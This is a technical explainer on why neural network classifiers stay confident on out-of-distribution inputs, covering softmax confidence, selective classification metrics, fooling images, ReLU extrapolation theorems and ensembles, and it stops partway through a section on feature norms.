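# Why neural classifiers are confident on out-of-distribution inputs, and whether generative novelty detection is a remedy

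## What does a classifier's confidence mean, and when is an input out of distribution?

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled examples. For each input, it also outputs a number between 0 and 1 that people commonly read as its confidence. After training, it may receive inputs that belong to none of the listed classes. For example, a network trained to classify handwritten digits may receive a letter of the alphabet, and such networks often label the letter as a digit with high confidence.

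Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when an input comes from a different source than the training data, so that the system can decline to answer or hand the case to a person. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) date the term to 2017 in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer is much older, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) put its age at sixty years in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. One proposed remedy for confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs is generative novelty detection, which adds a model of the training inputs and rejects inputs that don't fit that model. Whether this helps depends on what the classifier's confidence measures.

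### From logits to softmax confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum over all *K* classes:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses, and one photograph produces the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 58.32. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives 0.936 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.017 for horse, so the network classifies the photograph as a cat with a confidence of about 94%.

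When the same network receives a photograph of an aeroplane, it still computes three logits, and the division again makes the three results sum to one. All of the probability goes to cat, dog and horse, and none is left for "none of these". With three classes, the confidence cannot fall below one third, the value it takes when the logits are equal. Even equal probabilities would not show that the picture contains none of the three animals, because they are also the correct output for a blurred photograph that certainly shows one of them but gives no hint which.

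Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, base their critique of the field on this ambiguity. They separate label uncertainty (which training class an input belongs to) from OOD uncertainty (whether it comes from the training distribution). A cat-dog classifier may be confident about an aeroplane if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. Conversely, many ordinary training-type photographs show several objects, so a network is rightly unsure of the label even though the photograph is in distribution.

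The division also discards information. Subtracting ten from each logit in the example gives −6, −9 and −10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. A picture with high scores can therefore get the same confidence as one with low scores for every class. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, show two images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. Their network gave the first a confidence of 1.0 and the second 0.998. It classified the first correctly but ranked the true class of the second only 27th. A score computed from the logits before the division, essentially the logarithm of the softmax denominator, was 32.49 for the first image and 14.08 for the second.

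### p(y|x) and p(x)

There is a more general way to put the point. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the source of labelled data as a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

$$p(x,y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$$

The factor p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input, and p(x) describes how common inputs of that kind are. A discriminative classifier models only p(y|x). Its usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label. Guo and colleagues note that the expected value of this loss is lowest exactly when the network reproduces the true p(y|x). A classifier could therefore minimize its expected loss and still contain no estimate of p(x).

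A generative model describes the inputs themselves. Some generative models assign a density p(x) to an input, some only produce new examples, and some do both. One kind learns a separate density p(x|y) for each class and recovers the class probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

The denominator is p(x). Suppose the three animals are equally common, and a picture has densities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 under the cat, dog and horse models. The probability of cat is then 0.90, and p(x) is one third. If a second picture has densities a million times smaller under all three models, the probability of cat is still 0.90, because the factor of a million cancels, but p(x) falls to about 0.0000003. A discriminative classifier outputs only the class probabilities, which are the same for both pictures. The generative approach is appealing because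 it also provides p(x), which can be used, for instance, to reject inputs whose density falls below a threshold.

### Three problems that share the word "overconfidence"

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The average confidence of the five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while that of the 110-layer network was well above its accuracy. This result no longer describes neural networks in general, though people still cite it as if it did. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found several newer families of image model both more accurate and better calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found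 that later models are underconfident on familiar inputs. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of test photographs correctly with a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.094. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single fitted constant, reduced the error to 0.016.

Miscalibration on familiar inputs is a real problem, but some models are now underconfident rather than overconfident, and it can be corrected with little computation. Confidence on untaught classes is a different problem, because calibration compares confidence with accuracy over inputs that have a correct label on the list. When the three-class animal classifier is given an aeroplane, every answer is wrong, so accuracy is zero, but confidence cannot fall below one third. With a thousand classes the minimum is much lower, but fitting a constant on familiar photographs does not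 ensure that confidence on aeroplanes falls to that minimum. Akhavan Attar and colleagues also observe that temperature scaling can improve calibration on familiar data and still leave the classifier confident on unfamiliar inputs.

To make an adversarial example, an attacker might take a photograph of a cat and change its pixels slightly, choosing the changes so that the network misclassifies it. The picture still shows a cat, and "cat" is still one of the network's labels. Yang and colleagues therefore count adversarial examples as covariate shift, where the inputs change but the set of labels doesn't, rather than semantic shift, where new classes appear.

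OOD detection mainly addresses the remaining problem, inputs from classes that the network was never taught. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines an input as out of distribution when its true label lies outside the set of training labels. Yang and colleagues likewise require that OOD test data share no labels with the training data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, notes that some researchers also count a change of style or setting as OOD when the classes stay the same. Yang and colleagues accept this wider sense for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a system should perhaps refuse anything that departs from its training data. The narrow sense is the useful one for the question of confidence, because it is the only one that guarantees that every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

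Whether an input is out of distribution (OOD) depends on the training set. A handwritten "A" is OOD for a classifier trained on digits but in-distribution (ID) for one trained on letters.

Yang and colleagues use "novelty detection" to mean determining only whether an input belongs to any training class, and "open-set recognition" to mean also identifying the class when it does. They regard open-set recognition and OOD detection as the same problem, tested differently. Open-set researchers usually hold out some classes of one dataset, while OOD researchers use a second dataset.

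### Declining to answer, and how to score it

Geifman and El-Yaniv describe a selective classifier as a pair: an ordinary classifier *f*, and a selection function *g* that equals 1 where the system answers and 0 where it declines. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Selective risk is the error rate on that share,

$$R(f,g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the denominator is the coverage. The simplest selection function accepts an input when its softmax confidence reaches a threshold. A user can cap the risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk; *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) lays out both versions.

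For this purpose, confidence only has to rank inputs correctly, and its absolute value may be off. Declining low-confidence inputs can work very well on familiar data. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a network that classified 93.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and let it decline about a fifth of them, which reduced its error rate on the rest to 0.9%. They could also guarantee in advance, with 99.9% probability, that this error rate would stay below 1%. But the guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample used to set the threshold, so it no longer holds if a digit classifier is also given letters.

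Ten invented inputs to a digit classifier are enough to compute all the usual measures. Six are digits (ID) and four are letters (OOD), and any prediction for a letter counts as wrong.

| Input | What it shows | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | digit | 0.99 | right |
| B | digit | 0.97 | right |
| C | letter | 0.95 | wrong |
| D | digit | 0.93 | right |
| E | digit | 0.90 | right |
| F | letter | 0.85 | wrong |
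| G | digit | 0.80 | wrong |
| H | digit | 0.70 | right |
| I | letter | 0.60 | wrong |
| J | letter | 0.45 | wrong |

With a threshold of 0.90, the system answers A to E. Coverage is 50%, and the one wrong answer, C, makes the risk one in five, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 raises coverage to 80% and risk to three in eight, or 37.5%. If the test had contained only the six digits, coverage at the 0.90 threshold would have been 67% and risk zero, and nobody would have seen the error on C.

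The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input gets a higher confidence than a random OOD input. Six digits and four letters make 24 pairs. The digit has the higher confidence in two of the six pairs with C, four of the six with F, and all twelve with I or J, so the AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Li and colleagues compared photographs that show several labelled objects with photographs of classes absent from training, and confidence-type scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. Uncertainty about which label to choose lowers confidence on the first group, so those photographs are mistaken for novel ones.

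FPR@95 is the false positive rate, or the share of OOD inputs accepted, when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With only six digits, 95% rounds up to all six, so the threshold has to drop to 0.70. That threshold also accepts the OOD inputs C and F, so FPR@95 is 50%.

AUROC doesn't measure how high the confidence is. If every digit scored above 0.999 and every letter scored exactly 0.99, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, although the network would be 99% confident about every letter. Risk depends on the mix of inputs. If there were sixty digits in the same proportions instead of six, and the same four letters, the threshold of 0.90 would yield 41 answers with one error. The risk would fall from 20% to 2.4%, while AUROC and FPR@95 would stay the same.

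Benchmarks also differ in which class they call positive. *OpenOOD* (2022) treats ID inputs as positive, whereas *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD inputs as positive but still uses the ID inputs to set the FPR@95 threshold. The choice of positive class doesn't affect AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score gives the same value, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It can change FPR@95 a good deal. In the table, a threshold that had to catch 95% of the OOD inputs would have to reject all four letters, and would also reject the digits D, E, G and H, giving a false positive rate of 67%.

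### The datasets

The usual experiment trains a classifier on one collection of images and mixes images from another into the test. A few collections recur:

- MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, which LeCun and Cortes, in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, describe as normalised in size and centred.
- Omniglot has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems, each in 20 drawings by different people, by the count in *Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised* (2026); its makers, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, released it for research on learning a class from a single example.
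- notMNIST has the letters A to J from computer fonts, about 19,000 images cleaned by hand and 500,000 uncleaned, which Bulatov posted on the blog yaroslavvb (2011).
- FashionMNIST has 70,000 small grey images of clothing, shoes and bags in ten classes, in the same format as MNIST.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes.
- SVHN has small colour photographs of the digits in street-view house numbers.
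- ImageNet, in its standard version, has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes.

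## How confident are classifiers on classes they were never taught?

### Images built to fool a network

The best-known early evidence comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which tested whether networks that classify real images well also give confident labels to purpose-built images in which people recognise nothing. The networks were LeNet, a small network that misclassified 0.94% of MNIST digits, and AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with an error rate of 42.6%.

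Nguyen and colleagues made the pictures with an evolutionary algorithm. It starts from random images, changes one of them at random and feeds the result to the network. If the network's confidence in some class is higher than for any earlier image, the new image replaces the previous best for that class, and later changes build on it. The researchers ran two versions of the algorithm. In one, every pixel changed independently, which produced something like television static. In the other, a small auxiliary network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced stripes, symmetries and repeated shapes.

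On MNIST, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% after 200 generations, with images that look nothing like digits. On ImageNet, static images reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the thousand classes had an image that scored at least 99%. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, which is about the confidence AlexNet gives to real photographs. Many of them contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

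Many of the patterned images also fooled a second ImageNet network, which Nguyen and colleagues trained from different random starting weights. It gave 64% of the images the same label as the first network did, but both networks were at least 99% confident for only 6% of them. For digits, the figures were 46% and 27%.

They also tried adding the fooling images to the training data as an extra class. This worked on ImageNet, where the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. It failed on MNIST, where evolution still found new images that scored 99.99% confidence after fifteen rounds of retraining, even though a quarter of the training images then belonged to the extra class.

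These experiments show that confidence can be very high far from the training data, but not how often that happens, because the algorithm searched specifically for images that produced high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggested using p(x) to catch such images but could not test the idea, because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to ImageNet.

### Letters, photographs and noise

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured confidence on inputs that nobody had optimised. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST until it misclassified only 1.69% of the test digits, then gave it images from other sources. They also mixed digits with Omniglot characters, and later tests of generative classifiers reuse that mixture.

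| Input to the digit classifier | Mean confidence | AUROC against digits |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot characters | 86% | 0.96 |
| notMNIST letters | 92% | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in black and white | 87% | 0.95 |
| Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Uniform noise | 83% | 0.99 |

The table shows that confidence is badly wrong when read as a probability of being correct. Every answer to these inputs is wrong, yet average confidence is between 83% and 92%, where the minimum for ten classes is 10%. The digits that the network misclassified also had an average confidence of 86%, so a confidence of that size doesn't distinguish a misread digit from a foreign letter.

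The other claim is that confidence is often informative as a ranking. A digit gets higher confidence than an Omniglot character about 96% of the time. This is possible even though confidence on Omniglot averages 86%, because confidence on most digits is even closer to 100%. A user who wants to reject the Omniglot characters therefore has to set the threshold near 100%, since a threshold of 50% would accept most of them.

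A network can also be less confident on unfamiliar images without being better at distinguishing them from familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained two more networks, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tested them on photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes. The CIFAR-100 network was less confident about the scenes (56% on average, against 72% for the CIFAR-10 network), but its confidence was slightly worse at separating them from its own test images (an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.95). It was also much less accurate, with an error rate of 20.7% against 5%.

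Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, likewise note that an ideal softmax layer would spread its probability evenly over the classes for a novel input. Real softmax layers don't, but they still tend to give familiar inputs a much higher top probability than novel ones, so a threshold on that probability can help tell them apart.

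### More recent measurements of confidence

The 2016 figures come from one small network, and the 91% figure for noise is not typical of digit classifiers. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the mean confidence of several conventionally trained networks as a baseline for their own training method.

| Network and training set | Own test images | Images of untaught classes | Noise |
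|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99% | 82% (handwritten letters), 59% (clothing) | 11% |
| ResNet-18, FashionMNIST | 97% | 78% (digits), 94% (textures) | 92% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 86% (CIFAR-100), 84% (SVHN) | 86% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 83% | 56% (CIFAR-10), 48% (SVHN) | 92% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80% | 36% to 48% (five collections) | not reported |

Confidence on noise varies between networks. LeNet's is barely above the minimum of 10%, while the clothing classifier's is 92%. The two networks differ in both design and training set, so the comparison doesn't show what causes the gap. Confidence is more consistent on handwritten letters, where both digit classifiers are above 80%.

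The CIFAR-100 network assigns higher average confidence to noise than to its own test photographs, so its confidence is misleading even for ranking one against the other.

Tang and colleagues also repeated something close to the fooling experiment, adjusting random noise to raise the network's confidence. LeNet's average confidence rose from 11% to 95%. A network can therefore have appropriately low confidence on ordinary noise and still give near-certain labels to noise adjusted in this way.

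The ImageNet results look much better by average confidence. The ResNet-50 averaged 80% confidence on ImageNet test photographs and less than 50% on every outside collection. But its FPR@95 was between 53% and 72%, so a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the test photographs would also accept more than half of the images from each outside collection.

This is partly because the network misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet test photographs. A threshold that accepts 95% of all the photographs rejects only 5%, so it has to accept at least 79% of the misclassified ones, even if every photograph it rejects is misclassified. Misclassified photographs tend to have low confidence, so the threshold has to be low, and many images of untaught classes pass it. The problem is smaller on MNIST, because few digits are misclassified.

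### Fourteen ImageNet models and the striped textures

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a wider range of networks. They tested 14 ImageNet models, from the small ResNet-18 to large vision transformers pretrained on far more data, on three image collections. ImageNet-OOD contains photographs from the larger ImageNet catalogue whose classes are outside the standard 1,000. Textures contains close-ups of surfaces and patterns, and iNaturalist contains plants and animals.

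Ranking by softmax confidence gave an average FPR@95 of 66.5%. Li and colleagues also tried three other scores that use only the logits (the largest logit, the entropy of the class probabilities, and the energy score, which comes from the softmax denominator), and each averaged over 60%. An uninformative score would have an FPR@95 of 95%, since it would accept familiar and unfamiliar images at the same rate. All four scores are better than chance, but a system that relied on them would still accept most of the unfamiliar images.

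Larger models and more pretraining data help. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR@95 of softmax confidence fell from 83% for ResNet-18 to 56% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the largest model in the group. On Textures it fell from 71% to 48%.

These averages include classes on which the scores fail almost completely. On the "striped" category in Textures, all the logit-based scores performed about as well as random guessing. The distribution of confidence for striped images was nearly the same as for ordinary ImageNet photographs, and a ResNet-50 gave many striped images very high confidence.

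Li and colleagues deliberately produced a similar failure with a much smaller network. They trained a LeNet-5 only to distinguish automobiles from trucks, then showed it dogs. It confidently classified the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two.

The labels that such images receive can be arbitrary. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports ImageNet models' predictions for microscope images and for rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. Neither is an ImageNet class. The models scattered each kind of image across many unrelated labels rather than assigning it to one nearest class. The experiment recorded the labels but not the models' confidence in them.

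### Does a more accurate classifier rank better?

This problem does not necessarily disappear as classifiers improve. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that more accurate ones generally ranked unfamiliar images better, but the results varied more above about 75% accuracy. The models also differed in design and pretraining data, so any of these differences could explain the trend.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) removes most of that ambiguity by comparing 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet, that differ only in training method. It scores each model with 21 detection methods on eight out-of-distribution datasets.

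Detection improved with accuracy among models up to the standard model's accuracy of 76.19% (a rank correlation of 0.38), and it improved steeply when it used softmax confidence. Above that accuracy the correlation was −0.08, so newer training recipes that made the classifier more accurate made detection slightly worse on average, or at least no better. Developers had trained many of the less accurate models to resist adversarial examples, which lowers accuracy. The initial improvement may therefore reflect that kind of training as much as accuracy itself.

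Softmax confidence has a better record at a related task, detecting a classifier's errors on in-distribution inputs. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still treat it as the standard baseline for this task and cite evaluations in which no other logit-based score consistently beat it. Methods that measure distance in feature space, which were designed for OOD detection, usually did worse than confidence.

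Shin and Kim improved slightly on confidence by combining it with a measure of how typical an input's features are for its predicted class. The combination ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 test conditions. All of those conditions used taught classes in unusual renderings or settings. The results support using confidence to rank likely mistakes, but they don't change its poor results on untaught classes.

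### Text classifiers

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested classifiers on untaught classes by holding out some of the topics in three collections of text. A classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics had an average confidence of 65% on posts about five others, and its confidence separated taught from untaught topics with an AUROC of only 0.75. Confidence separated them much better on news stories. A classifier trained on six subjects averaged 72% confidence on two untaught ones, with an AUROC of 0.92, and one trained on forty averaged 47% on twelve untaught ones, with an AUROC of 0.95.

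Li and colleagues later tested a version of the pretrained language model BART that was trained on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right on 96.3% of familiar test pairs. They then gave it pairs from SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. On SNLI, the FPR@95 was 95% to 96% for all four logit-based scores, which is no better than chance. On QNLI, it was 83% to 88% in their detailed results, but their main text gives a figure above 92%.

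The SNLI result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so the model can be confident and correct about a pair of captions. The scores don't distinguish SNLI from MultiNLI, but a user who only wants right answers might not want them to. QNLI is closer to an untaught task, because its labels indicate whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

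The same caution applies to one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's results. They trained a network to tag parts of speech in newspaper text and then ran it on blogs, where its average confidence was 93% and the AUROC was 0.61. But blogs contain nouns and other parts of speech the network was taught, so this result doesn't isolate its confidence on new classes.

### Models without a fixed list of classes

Many current vision systems learn from images paired with text and can compare a photograph with any phrase a user supplies, which makes it harder to say what they were never taught. The same problem can arise with ordinary classifiers. Li and colleagues found that detection on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for models whose pretraining had included the larger ImageNet catalogue, the source of the supposedly unfamiliar images.

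In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed list with a separate boundary for each model. A concept counts as out of distribution for a model if the similarity the model computes between an image and the concept's phrase is no higher than a threshold. They use 2,000 background images to set the threshold so that only about 5% of such images would exceed it for any phrase in the test.

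They applied this to 37 models released between 2021 and 2025, using 30,752 images of 553 concepts, including fictional things and things that have changed over time. The share of images whose concept a model recognised ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%. On a harder subset, models released in 2021 averaged 22.8%, followed by 48.4% for 2022, 41.1% for 2023, 51.4% for 2024 and 52.4% for 2025, so later models were not always better. Luo and colleagues chose the harder images for their low similarity to the right phrase under one of the older models, so the subset's difficulty partly reflects how the images were selected. The benchmark can identify concepts that a model doesn't recognise, but it doesn't measure whether the model would then give a confident wrong answer.

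In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) tested vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about pictures. The pictures showed birds, dogs, aircraft, cars or food, and the options described similar classes, such as different species of bird. In one experiment, they replaced the correct option with "none of the above", an answer that a softmax classifier lacks. The models answered correctly in only 3% to 33.5% of cases.

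That result measures accuracy, so it doesn't show how confident the models were in the wrong options they chose. The newest models Atabuzzaman and colleagues studied, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

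## Why does confidence stay high on unfamiliar inputs?

Classifiers show high confidence on classes they were not trained on partly because of what the training loss rewards, partly because of how logits behave away from the training data, and partly because of the features the network learns. Deep networks often do become less confident on unfamiliar images, but rarely by enough.

### The training loss covers only the taught classes

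The usual loss (the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability) is calculated only on the training examples, so aeroplanes don't affect the loss of a network trained only on cats, dogs and horses. Two networks can therefore have the same loss but very different confidence on aeroplanes. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) traces the problem to the fact that deep networks are designed for "closed set" recognition, where every test input is assumed to belong to one of the training classes.

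On the training classes, greater confidence in the correct class always lowers the loss. Suppose there are two classes and the correct logit exceeds the other by 2. The softmax then gives the correct class a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.127. If the gap grows to 10, the probability rises to 99.995% and the loss falls to about 0.00005. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling the weights and biases of its last layer doubles every gap and lowers the loss again, so no moderate level of confidence minimises the loss.

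Developers usually restrain this growth with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) notes that weight decay by itself reduces overconfidence. But confidence can still be extreme, as in *ADS-C* (2026), which reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with a median confidence above 0.99999 on its evaluation images.

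An experiment by Hein and colleagues shows that confidence on noise stays high partly because ordinary training doesn't penalize it. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one with an added penalty for confidence on noise images. Mean confidence on the same kind of noise was 82.5% without the penalty and 10% with it, the lowest possible with ten classes. Both networks misclassified 8.87% of the test photographs. The design therefore allowed low confidence on noise. The penalty also reduced confidence on street-view digits, from 80% to 33%, but barely changed it on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data (76.4% to 76.1%). The missing penalty therefore explains confidence on noise well, but explains confidence on new kinds of animals and vehicles less well.

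### Confidence grows with distance from the boundary

A classifier with two classes and two input features is enough to show what logits do where there is no data. Suppose the gap between its logits is 2*x*₁, with no constant (bias) term, so that the second feature has no effect. The decision boundary, where each class gets 50%, is the line *x*₁ = 0. A training example at (1, 0) has a gap of 2, which gives a confidence of

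$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}=0.88$$

Multiplying the input by five moves it to (5, 0). The gap becomes 10 and the confidence rises to 99.995%. If all the training examples lie near (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the classifier is more confident about this distant point than about any of them.

Confidence depends only on a point's distance from the boundary, not on its distance from the training data. The point (0, 1000) is much farther from the data, but it gets 50% because it lies on the boundary. The point (1, 1000) gets 88%, the same as the training example. The classifier has no term that measures closeness to the training data.

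### The theorem for ReLU networks

Many deep networks are piecewise linear because they use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any input, each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, all the layers combine into one affine map, *f*(*x*) = *Vx* + *a*, where *V* is a matrix with one row per class and *a* is a constant vector. Inputs with the same on-off pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and there are finitely many patterns. Convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling preserve this piecewise linear structure.

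Hein and colleagues prove that confidence in such a network tends to 1 along almost every ray from the origin. Take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing factor *t*. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, and there are only finitely many regions, so from some point on the ray stays in a single region. In that region the logit of class *k* is *t*⟨*v*ₖ, *x*⟩ + *a*ₖ, where *v*ₖ is the *k*-th row of *V*. Each logit now changes at a constant rate. Let *m* be the class whose logit has the highest rate. Its probability is

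$$p(y=m\mid tx)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq m}e^{\,t\langle v_k-v_m,\,x\rangle+a_k-a_m}}$$

Every product ⟨*v*ₖ − *v*ₘ, *x*⟩ is negative, so every term of the sum shrinks to zero as *t* grows, and the probability tends to 1. The two-class example follows the same pattern, with a single region that covers the whole plane.

The proof requires a single class to have the highest rate, so Hein and colleagues assume that no region's matrix has two identical rows. Different rows can still tie, but only in a negligible set of directions, so the theorem covers "almost" every ray. If two identical rows shared the highest rate, the gap between their classes would stay constant, and the two could split the probability indefinitely. Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, and they point out that the theorem could then fail only for rays that end in such a region.

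Temperature scaling doesn't help, because the gaps between the scaled logits still grow without limit. A temperature of 5 reduces the gap of 10 in the linear example to 2, and the confidence drops back to 88%. Multiplying the input by another factor of five returns it to 99.995%. Declining to answer below a confidence threshold fails for the same reason, since a large enough *t* pushes the confidence above any threshold short of 1.

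The softmax alone is not to blame for this. Hein and colleagues also analyse a radial basis function (RBF) network, which computes each logit from the distances between the input and the *N* training examples:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N}c_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

Far from all the examples, every exponential is close to zero. All the logits are then close to zero, and the softmax gives each of the *K* classes a probability of nearly 1/*K*. The theorem also says how far is far enough. Let *r* be the distance to the nearest training example, and let *C* be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their coefficients. Every class probability is within ε of 1/*K* whenever

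$$r^2\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{C}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}$$

With ten classes, γ = 1, *C* = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep every probability between 9% and 11%. Hein and colleagues say that finding a similar guarantee for neural networks is an important open problem.

### From unbounded inputs to images

The ReLU theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so an image can't be scaled indefinitely. Hein and colleagues tested whether scaling images has a similar effect anyway. They multiplied images of uniform noise by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range, so they moved those values back into it. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of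 these images still received more than 95% confidence.

High confidence is therefore also possible when pixel values stay inside the range, but the test images were unusual. With a factor of 28.1, about 96% of the pixel values are clipped to the maximum, which leaves an almost white picture. The experiment doesn't show that the same mechanism operates on photographs of objects the classifier wasn't trained on. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) ask whether a digit with magnified pixel values should even count as out of distribution.

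The theorem also assumes piecewise linear units, while many newer networks use GELU, a smooth alternative. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that the extension to smooth functions isn't automatic. They found that a GELU network diverged on both sides of its training data, although the shape of a single unit suggests that it would flatten out on one side. This measurement of extrapolation doesn't prove anything about softmax confidence.

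### Ensembles and other uncertainty estimates

Researchers often try to get a better estimate of uncertainty by combining several networks. An ensemble averages the class probabilities of networks that developers trained separately, and Monte Carlo dropout obtains several predictions from one network by switching off random units. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, examine what happens to such estimates far from the data. They scale one input feature at a time, as might happen when one measurement in a patient's record is extreme, and they consider four measures:

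- the highest average class probability;
- the variance of the class probabilities across networks;
- the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest when the classes are equally likely;
- the mutual information between the prediction and the network's parameters, which is high when the networks disagree.

They prove that all four settle at fixed values as the feature grows, assuming that in each network's final region every feature affects every logit.

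The theorem shows that extra distance from the data eventually stops adding uncertainty, but it doesn't show that every ensemble is overconfident, because the ensemble's confidence can level off at a high or low value. If four networks in an ensemble are certain of "dog" far from the data and a fifth is certain of "cat", the average stays at 80% for dog however far the input moves. A more even split would leave the ensemble properly uncertain. The first version of the paper (2020) made the stronger claim that all these measures approach certainty, under an assumption about how class probabilities rise or fall with each feature. The published version proves near-certainty only for the softmax confidence of a single network.

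Ulmer and Cinà illustrate the result on two interlocking crescents of points. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble produced large open areas of constant certainty that stretched away from the data. These areas were less apparent in an ensemble whose members were encouraged to differ during training.

Li and colleagues raise a separate objection to relying on disagreement between networks. A larger training set determines a network's parameters more precisely, so the networks that fit it agree more, but extra photographs of cats and dogs don't make aeroplanes any more familiar. In their three-class test, detection of unfamiliar images got worse as the training set grew, and approached that of a single network.

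### Why confidence often falls anyway

If extrapolation were the whole story, confidence would be a poor guide to which images are unfamiliar. In fact it often ranks them fairly well, as it did when Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed Omniglot characters with digits. Pearce and colleagues set out to explain this, and they start from the last layer. The logit of class *k* is the product of a weight vector *w*ₖ and the feature vector *z*, which one can write as

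$$w_k\cdot z=\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

where θₖ is the angle between the two vectors. A long feature vector that points in the direction of one class's weights produces high confidence.

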